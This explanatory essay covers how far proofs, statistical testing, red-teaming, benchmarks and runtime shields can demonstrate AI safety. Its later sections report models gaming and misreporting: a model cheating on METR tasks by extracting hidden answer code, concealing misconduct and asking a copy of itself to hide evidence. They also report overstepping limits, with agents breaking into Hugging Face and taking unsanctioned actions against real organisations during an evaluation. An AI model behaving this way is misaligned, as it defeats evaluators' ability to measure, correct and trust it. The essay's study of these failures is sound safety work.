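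The third result concerns single decisions. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) combines an input, the system's output and a policy into one string x, and asks whether the output complies with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a million random coin flips almost certainly have a complexity near a million. According to the theorem, every sound formal theory has a threshold, and for every n above it, the theory cannot prove of any particular string x that "x is compliant and K(x) is greater than n".

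To see why, suppose the theory could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then go through the theory's proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement for this n, and print the x it mentions. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about 20 bits. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long, which contradicts the claim that printing x takes a program of more than a million bits.

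Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity, but this doesn't follow if a program can check compliance. Suppose a case contains a long, noisy camera recording, a motor command, and a rule that the command must keep the mop ten centimetres from a point marked in the recording. Checking the command takes only simple arithmetic, and a theory strong enough for that arithmetic can prove that the command complies, however complex the recording is. The theory can't prove that the recording is complex, but safety doesn't require that proof. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead, but if the conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no such proof in the theory.

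The papers by Hasan, Pérez-Acle and Franco and Gershenson list no journal or conference, so it is best to treat them as unreviewed preprints. The first version of Panigrahy and Sharan's paper doesn't list one either.

### The debate over guaranteed safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for a much larger role for proof in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). They expected AI to do much of the work of finding proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

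Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024, *Formal Verification is Overrated*). He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He says he likes formal verification as one method among several, but objects to papers that claim too much for it.

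Moving the problem can still help if the new problem is easier than the old one. For example, the proof of the robot's stopping distance replaces a vague worry about slippery floors with the claim that μ never falls below 0.1, which someone can test by measuring.

The two sides have argued most sharply about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds criticises Tegmark and Omohundro for proposing to require a proof that the DNA such a machine makes is safe for humans, which he says would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Whether or not that estimate is right, he is clearly right that nobody knows how to prove something so broad. But advocates of guaranteed safety have also described a narrower property, that a machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could try to verify that the machine's software compares every order with a list of known pathogens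 and refuses any that match. The biological knowledge would go into the list, and the proof would not cover any dangerous sequence missing from it.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this line of research. David Dalrymple, who led the 2024 paper, set up ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's founding document, *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), he wrote that he believed people would eventually be able to build auditable models of the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. He also acknowledged that verifying fully general AI may be impossible, and proposed using such AI to develop certifiable solutions to specified tasks.

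The programme first set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It aimed to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team wanted to use reinforcement learning to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. Grid operators had not adopted reinforcement learning for this because it lacked safety guarantees.

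The plan has since changed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised AI for the programme because AI companies' models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though the existing projects continued. By May 2026 the £18 million had gone to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

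Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it. Its applications are mainly in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its current call for proposals, ARIA wants machine-checked proofs of important security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each verified system to test its security.

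ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of the gatekeeper, so the change doesn't show that the critics were right about modelling the physical world. But it has moved the programme towards problems where the world model is easiest to get right. Security software interacts mainly with a processor, other software and whatever messages an attacker can send. Engineers built most of that and wrote down how it should behave. Ammann still lists power grids and supply chains as later applications.

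### Designing systems so that they can be verified

Omohundro replies to the critics that engineers should design systems so that they can be verified, instead of building them first and looking for a proof afterwards. This fully answers anyone who uses Rice's theorem to argue that verification is hopeless, because the theorem is about arbitrary programs and engineers can choose which programs to write. There is also practical evidence from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which attackers spent a long time trying to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that the verified components, including the seL4 kernel, held up.

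Design can also shrink the world model. If the office's owners move every socket two metres up the wall and the robot's arm reaches only one metre, the proof about the mop no longer needs a model of friction or drips, though it still depends on somebody measuring the arm and the wall.

Engineers can specify properties narrow enough to prove, but then they have to argue that those properties add up to safety. Franco and Gershenson claim that agents which are provably safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, suppose an office corridor is 2 metres wide and the fire rules require 1 metre to stay clear. One robot 0.8 metres wide can park there and leave 1.2 metres, but two parked side by side leave only 0.4 metres.

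A restricted design also has to stay restricted. Franco and Gershenson show that a list of approved tools offers little protection if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can give the interpreter a dangerous program as data. Hatfield-Dodds similarly points out that an AI that only gives advice becomes an agent if someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out each answer automatically.

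Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he also doubts that such software will match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. The image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be easy to certify already lost some ordinary accuracy as a result. If verifiable systems are weaker, companies will be tempted to build unverifiable ones, and Omohundro's reply then works only if customers or governments insist on proof. The gatekeeper was meant to lead to international agreement on requiring proof, but Ammann wrote in May 2026 that timely agreement had become less likely.

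## How much safety can testing demonstrate?

If companies build AI systems that nobody can verify, most of the evidence about their safety will have to come from tests. A test that produces a failure shows at least that the system can fail, but it is harder to say what follows when every test goes well.

### What a run of clean tests allows

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and engineers run n independent tests that resemble those uses. Each test goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers don't know p, but they can work out how large it could be before a clean run became surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so they solve

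(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the highest rate that fits the results reasonably well. The true rate may be far lower or even zero. Using 99% instead raises the bound to about 4.6/n. One failure among the n tests raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

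The office robot kept its wet mop away from the sockets for forty weeks. With n = 40, the equation gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the weekly failure rate. A robot that wets a socket in one week out of fourteen would still have about a 5% chance of going forty weeks without doing so. For a chatbot with ten million uses a day, the bound is as follows.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures a day at that rate |
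|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 720,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 3 |

Whether 30,000 failures a day would matter depends on the failure. Users will cope if the chatbot gets a date wrong, but even three failures a day would be far too many if each one gave someone working instructions for a weapon.

### Rare disasters

In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing 3 by the 2013 death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

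Even this is optimistic, because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause an average of three deaths over that distance and so have only a 5% chance of passing. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that measuring safety accurately could be impossible until a great many of the cars are on the roads.

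By the same arithmetic, safety against common harms takes far fewer miles to demonstrate. Police and other records showed 77 injuries per 100 million miles of human driving, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers. Google's test fleet covered 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. A company could therefore show through test driving that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, while still knowing very little about the rate of fatal crashes.

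Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the software would fail on average once every ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Such a strict requirement is reasonable. According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), even a rate of one failure in a billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

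Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. Flight software handles around ten inputs a second, so testing it takes as long as a real flight. If a system receives only one input a day, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the same one-in-a-billion requirement needs about 1.3 years of testing. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

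Chatbots share some of this advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and collect ten million answers fairly quickly. But a person or a program then has to judge them. Butler and Finelli warned that judging the output often takes longer than running the software.

### Starting from some confidence

Littlewood and Strigini turn the question round and ask how long a system will keep working, given that it has worked so far. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance that a system with t₀ clean hours behind it survives another t hours is

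t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one in two, and the chance of another 10,000 is one in eleven. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

The safety record of passenger aircraft suggests that their certification is some evidence of safety. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that regulators never rely on testing alone. They also require evidence about how engineers designed and built the software, which gives them some confidence before testing begins that it contains no serious faults. If that confidence is 95%, then after n hours without failure, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is below 4%, even if the remaining 5% of doubt is spread over failure rates in the least favourable way. For the observer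 who started with no view, the chance of a failure over the same period was ten in eleven.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using this multiplier in stages. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing would support the claim that it will fly safely that year. A safe first year then supports a claim about a second year with more flight hours, and so on. The scheme requires the initial 95%, which has to come from understanding how the system works inside. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, because training on examples produces a system whose workings are opaque. The developer of a large neural network is therefore much closer to the observer with no view than to the aircraft regulator.

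Repairing faults as testing reveals them brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the faults that remain after repair rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the repair are weaker evidence that the repaired system is reliable.

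### Whether the tests resemble real use

The bound of 3/n holds only if the engineers draw their tests at random from the situations the system will meet in use. Suppose that in 2% of real weeks somebody moves a desk while the robot is mopping, and that the robot always wets a socket when this happens. If nobody moves a desk during the tests, the robot will pass a million of them, and the calculated bound will be 0.0003% even though the real failure rate is 2%.

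Drawing tests properly is hard even for ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby list four requirements: an accurate description of how people will use the system, random sampling from that description, a test environment that reproduces the real one, and a correct way to judge success and failure. Conditions must also stay the same after the tests. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list defence of the driving calculation in which Strigini states explicitly that it assumes neither the car nor the pattern of driving changes.

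Some of these faults weaken the bound by a calculable amount. If the judge notices only half of all failures, a clean run of n tests gives a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, so a thousand clean tests would allow up to 60,000 failures a day in the chatbot example. If a thousand test questions are really fifty questions in twenty wordings each, and the chatbot treats every wording of a question alike, then the engineers have only fifty independent tests and a bound of about 6%.

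Models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently in the two, tests without failures put no upper bound on how often the model fails in real use.

Testing is also difficult because some people try to make systems misbehave. A string of words that makes a chatbot ignore its rules may be so odd that no ordinary user would ever type it, so a random sample of past conversations would not contain it. Once someone finds the string and posts it online, thousands of people may use it the same day.

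### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail. Random testing might need ten million conversations to find a one-in-ten-million failure, but a person with a good guess about the system's weaknesses might find it in a day. Any failure the red team finds is conclusive, like a counterexample from a verifier, because anyone can rerun the input and see the result.

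A red team that finds no failures provides much weaker evidence. It shows only that these people, using these methods for this much time, did not find one. The 3/n formula doesn't apply because the team chose its inputs deliberately, and 10,000 failed attacks are little evidence about whether the next attacker's method will work. *Science of Safe AI* criticises attacks on language models for still depending on hand-written prompts, and calls for defences that also hold against kinds of attack the developers have not seen.

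For the same reason, a 30% success rate for the attacks doesn't mean that the system fails in 30% of its uses, or even in 30% of malicious ones. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about stress testing, in which engineers put software under unusually harsh conditions. They thought such testing was much more useful for finding bugs than for measuring how dependable the software is.

### Benchmarks with broken tasks

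AI companies do much of their testing with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking. Many benchmarks measure what a system can do rather than whether it behaves well, but companies use the results to decide how dangerous a model might be and what protection it needs. A marking error can therefore lead a company to misjudge the danger or choose the wrong protection.

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks from the history of real software projects. A model has to change the software, and hidden tests check whether the new feature works and the existing ones still do. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark that was contaminated, meaning that models' training data included material from the tasks. By July, OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro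 too.

In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review looked closely at the other 445 tasks, so the counts exclude any broken tasks the filter missed.

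The faults can make scores too low or too high. Some hidden tests reject correct work because they require details that aren't in the instructions, while others check too little and accept incomplete work. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents.

In eight months, the best models had gone from passing 23.3% of the tasks to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, because only 70% are sound. Its success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if it passed about a third of them. A pass also doesn't always mean that the model solved the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a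 company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying the solutions from the projects' records.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an audit that undercut advice it had given five months earlier. The audit relied on AI agents to find faults that would have taken people a lot of work to find at this scale. Progress in AI therefore makes benchmarks easier to check, though it also makes them obsolete sooner.

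### Long tasks and cheating

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on all of them, and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. (The growth of these horizons is a matter for forecasting. What matters here is how well METR can measure one model.)

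The difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. If a model succeeds on about half of 31 tasks, the 95% margin of error on its success rate is about 18 percentage points either way, even if the tasks are a fair sample of long work. In March, METR added that no task in the set takes more than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Fitting a different reasonable curve could lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

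The tasks are also mostly about software. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A single horizon therefore can't measure what a model can do in general.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the result depended on how it counted cheating. METR says a model cheats when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same software.

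| How METR treats the attempts that involved cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally records cheating as a failure because a model that cheats has not done the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule may understate its ability. Excluding the attempts avoids counting them as either successes or failures, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes, which gives the highest figure, rewards the model for finding a hole in the test environment. That skill matters for safety, but it isn't the one the tasks were meant to measure.

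Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied largely on evidence from outside its own test, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

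### What testing does well

Testing is still very effective at finding fairly common failures. If a system misbehaves in 1% of its uses, a thousand representative tests have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing the problem.

Testing also doesn't need a complete specification. An engineer who watches the robot vacuum up an earring will know that something has gone wrong, even if the specification doesn't mention jewellery. Most harms are much easier to recognise than to define in advance. But testers can recognise only the harms they can see, and two testers may disagree about what they saw.

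A test runs on the real system, so there is no need to check whether a mathematical model of it left something out. Size is also much less of an obstacle for testing than for formal verification. Engineers routinely test language models thousands of times larger than any network in the 2026 verification competition.

Testing and monitoring have also caught behaviour that nobody knows how to rule out by proof. METR reports that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, based partly on METR's own pre-deployment evaluation and partly on incidents OpenAI found by monitoring the model's use inside the company. In some of these incidents, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR took some comfort from the discovery, because if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic effort to gain power. METR attributes the detection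 partly to OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

METR is more worried about a later model that shows far fewer faults. Such a model might really behave better, or it might have learned to avoid detection, and the test results would be the same either way. METR thinks the second possibility is especially plausible because Sol already reasoned about METR's evaluation environment. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell the two apart, and they don't normally get it in pre-release evaluations.

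## Why do results for one system say little about the next?

Suppose the engineers have proved that the office robot never brings a wet mop near a socket, and then a new version comes out. To apply the old result to the new robot, they also need to know that the two robots are alike in every respect the result depends on. Neither the old proof nor the old tests can establish this. Muehlhauser and Hibbard concluded that formal methods and testing apply only to particular systems that already exist.

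The premise is easier to check for a proof than for a test. A proof comes with its assumptions written down, such as which actions the robot can take and where each one leads, so the engineers can check them against the new robot. The records of forty clean weeks don't show which conditions the result depended on. The old robot may have avoided the sockets because of something it learned in training, or because its battery never lasted long enough for it to reach the corner where most of them are. In the second case, the forty weeks would be irrelevant to a robot with a bigger battery, and the engineers couldn't tell that from the test records.

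### Four kinds of change

Retraining keeps a network's design but changes its weights, and a proof about the old weights may not hold for the new ones, even if the change is small. For example, the output y of the small network with two ReLU units provably never exceeds 1. But if retraining moves one weight from 1 to 1.1, so that h₁ = max(0, 1.1x₁ − x₂), then x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 1.1. The engineers could have prepared for this by treating the weight as an unknown between 0.9 and 1.1, as the braking proof treated friction. Splitting into cases then shows that y never exceeds 1.1 for any weight in that range. This proof covers infinitely many networks, but its bound is looser. In a large network, where retraining can change every weight at once, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

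Retraining also makes old test results unreliable, though the tests can be reused. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules) from earlier rounds of testing, then attacked it with newer automated methods. The newer attacks matter because a retrained model can resist every old jailbreak and still have weaknesses its predecessor lacked.

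A larger network has new units as well as new weights, so verifiers usually have to start again on a harder problem. Old tests can also mislead badly, since a weak system may be harmless only because it lacks ability. Suppose a chatbot gave no working instructions for a weapon in 10,000 tests because it knew too little chemistry. The bound on its failure rate calculated from those tests was sound, but it gives no reason to think a larger chatbot that knows the chemistry is safe.

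Adding tools or memory to the robot doesn't change its camera network, so a robustness proof about that network still holds, but results about the whole robot may not. For example, if its makers add an arm that can lift a bucket, the proof about the mop still assumes a list of possible actions that doesn't include pouring water over a socket.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard were most concerned about a change to a new learning principle, because nobody can list in advance the states of a robot that builds its own model of the office. Test results for such a robot also go out of date, because it keeps learning while it is in use.

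Proofs about the software around a network, such as those for the seL4 kernel, can still hold after all four changes, as long as the engineers do not grant new permissions along with the new tools.

### What changed between successive models

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%. In September, Astra scored 62.7%.

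That figure comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the same harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. We can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from scale, because successive models also differ in their data and training. But an engineer who in March had relied on AI models being unable to work out an unfamiliar system would have seen that assumption fail about six months later.

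ARC Prize also ran Astra on a second harness, the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Astra's score, Standard harness | Astra's score, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
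| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the same two features had already tripled Sol's score in July. With them, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. A low score on one harness therefore does not show the limit of what the same weights can do with better memory. It is also easy to confuse a change of harness with a change of model. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses were different.

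A new model can differ from the last in its tendencies as well as its abilities. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An estimate for Astra based on an earlier model's rate in the same simulations would have been too low.

Retesting did reveal the change. AISI could compare Astra's behavior with that of its predecessors without understanding what had changed inside Astra.

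On OpenAI's own test, the change went in the opposite direction. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards in its released version, did this 48% of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

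These results are compatible with AISI's because the tests put the models in different situations. But they show that, even for a single model, predicting the result of one test from another requires assuming that the two situations are alike. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limits on how far its results generalise.

Retesting also means running the new system, which can itself be dangerous. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. Testers who wait until a new model exists to learn about it may therefore discover its dangers too late to prevent harm.

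### Learning steps that preserve a proof

A result is most likely to carry over when the new system differs from the last by one small, known change. Diana Spears studied this case in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011), written under her earlier name, Diana Gordon. The citation is to the online edition of the paper, which won an award in 2001.

Her example is a mission to another planet in which one rover collects samples, a second rover carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. Each machine follows a plan made of states joined by arrows, and each arrow has a condition that determines which actions take the machine along it. The engineers might require that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. This is an invariance property, meaning that something must never happen. They might also require that whenever the first rover delivers, the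 lander eventually receives, which is a response property.

Learning can delete an arrow from a plan or narrow the arrow's condition so that fewer actions satisfy it. Gordon proves that neither change can break any property expressible in the logic she uses. A plan has a property if every sequence of actions it allows has that property, and these changes only remove sequences. Deleting an arrow between delivery and receipt removes the whole sequence, including the delivery, so it can't leave samples delivered but not received. A deletion that removed every sequence would leave the plan safe but useless, so the learner has to check that some behaviour remains.

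Adding an arrow or widening a condition comes with no such guarantee, because the change may allow the action that the engineers wanted to rule out.

Learning can also move a condition from one arrow to another that leaves the same state. If this makes no new state or action reachable, it preserves every invariance property. Gordon identifies three operations of this kind, but they can still break response properties. Suppose the office robot must eventually dry its mop after wetting it, and it learns to stay where it is in circumstances where it used to go to the drying rack. It can't reach any socket that it couldn't reach before, but it may now stay in the corridor forever without drying the mop.

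Even the guarantee for invariance properties fails if several machines learn separately. Suppose the lander learns to keep transmitting at a point where it used to switch to receiving. Its own plan has no new state, but the second rover may now be delivering while the lander is still transmitting, which the old plans made impossible. Deleting arrows or narrowing conditions remains safe no matter how many machines are learning.

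For changes without a guarantee, Gordon timed her programs for partial rechecking. She ran them on plans for three machines with 45 states each, which have 45³, or 91,125, joint states. The table gives average times, which in the last two rows include rebuilding the joint plan.

| Change to the plan | Property | Full check | Check of the affected part | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening a condition, specialised program | Response | 2,871 seconds | 0.000006 seconds | about 480 million |
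| Widening a condition, general program | Response | 2,871 seconds | 2,424 seconds | 1.2 |
| Widening a condition, specialised program | Invariance | 0.21 seconds | 0.000002 seconds | about 100,000 |
| Redirecting any one transition | Invariance | 0.40 seconds | 0.0018 seconds | about 230 |
| Redirecting any one transition | Response | 0.77 seconds | 0.093 seconds | about 8 |

The half-billion-fold speed-up comes from a program that looks only at the altered arrow and applies a few simple checks, such as whether the wider condition adds an action that calls for a response. It never approves an unsafe change, but half of its verdicts on these plans were false alarms. The general program raised no false alarms, but the time it saved was not statistically significant. Gordon argues that the false alarms matter less than they seem to, because an agent can discard a rejected change and try many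 others in the time one full check would take.

These results depend on knowing exactly which part of the plan the learning changed. Training a neural network usually adjusts many weights at once, and a weight doesn't correspond to an arrow that somebody could delete. In her interview with MIRI, Spears said she had always found formal methods hard to scale to complex real-world problems and had moved over her career towards checking systems while they run.

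### Shields

A shield combines a check at run time with a proof made in advance. Suppose a tank can hold 10 units of water, and its level rises by at most 1 unit per step when the inlet valve is open. A controller operates the valve, but the shield forces the valve shut whenever the level is above 9.

If the level is at most 10 now, it will still be at most 10 after the next step. If it is above 9, the valve is shut and the level can't rise. If it is 9 or below, it rises by at most 1, so it can't pass 10. The same argument applies to every later step, so a tank that starts with at most 10 units never overflows.

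The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so the controller could be a timer, a neural network with a trillion weights, or a program that no one has written yet. Its makers can retrain it, enlarge it or base it on a new learning principle without affecting the guarantee. The proof is therefore a counterexample to the claim that formal methods apply only to existing systems.

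But the proof depends on how much the pump adds per step. If somebody installs a pump that adds 2 units per step, the controller may open the valve at 8.5 and the level will reach 10.5. The engineers can restore the guarantee by forcing the valve shut above 8. More generally, if a pump adds at most r units per step, the valve has to shut above 10 − r. Engineers can apply that rule to pumps that nobody has built yet, but only if they know r.

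*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a general method for computing shields. Engineers supply a specification and an abstraction, which is a coarse description of how the environment may respond to each action. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move that the abstraction allows. It starts with the set of all states that meet the specification and removes those from which the environment could force the system out of this set in the next step, whatever the system does. It repeats this until no such states are left. The shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the system within the remaining states.

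This method lets the shield act before anything goes wrong. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a tank holds 100 litres and fills at up to 2 litres a second, and its valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 93 litres while nobody is drawing water, the tank can take in 6 litres and reach 99 before the valve may close again. The shield therefore keeps the valve from opening above 93 litres.

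The amount of computation needed to build a shield depends on the specification and the abstraction, not on the size of the learning system, so shields are attractive for networks far too large to verify. A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace any unsafe action the learner chooses. The second method works even with a controller that is already trained.

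However, the shield has to stay on after training, because a controller whose unsafe choices were corrected may never have learned to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues note that if training gives an unsafe choice the reward earned by the shield's safe replacement, that choice may even become part of the controller's optimal policy. So a perfect record with the shield on is no evidence of how the same controller would behave with it off.

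The guarantee also stops holding when the environment does something the abstraction rules out. A rise of 2 units in one step would show that somebody had changed the pump. The engineers could make the shield raise an alarm when this happens, but the tank might already be overflowing by then.

Writing the abstraction has become easier for simulated environments. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates a model from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training begins. The user doesn't have to write or inspect the model. In one grid world, an agent has to cross a slippery floor without ending up in lava. In another, it has to escape an adversary, and the software computes the shield for the adversary's worst-case moves. The software can generate these models because a grid world is already a computer program with rules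 it can copy. For an office, an engineer would still have to write the description and check it against the building.

New tools can also undo the guarantee. The proof about the tank no longer holds if the controller gains a second inlet that the shield can't close, or a way to alter the level sensor. Spears told MIRI that safety mechanisms should be separate from an autonomous system's control and disconnected from the internet, to prevent tampering.

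### Is the 2014 claim right?

Muehlhauser and Hibbard's claim fits how people usually practise verification. For example, each robustness proof in the 2026 competition concerned one particular trained network. The claim is also largely right about testing, because testers need a system to run.

That claim is too strong for formal methods in general, because some proofs cover many systems. The tank's shield works with every possible controller, and Gordon's result about deletion holds for every plan that deletion can produce from a safe one. A proof can cover systems that don't exist yet if engineers state what those systems and their surroundings must be like and prove the result for everything that fits the description.

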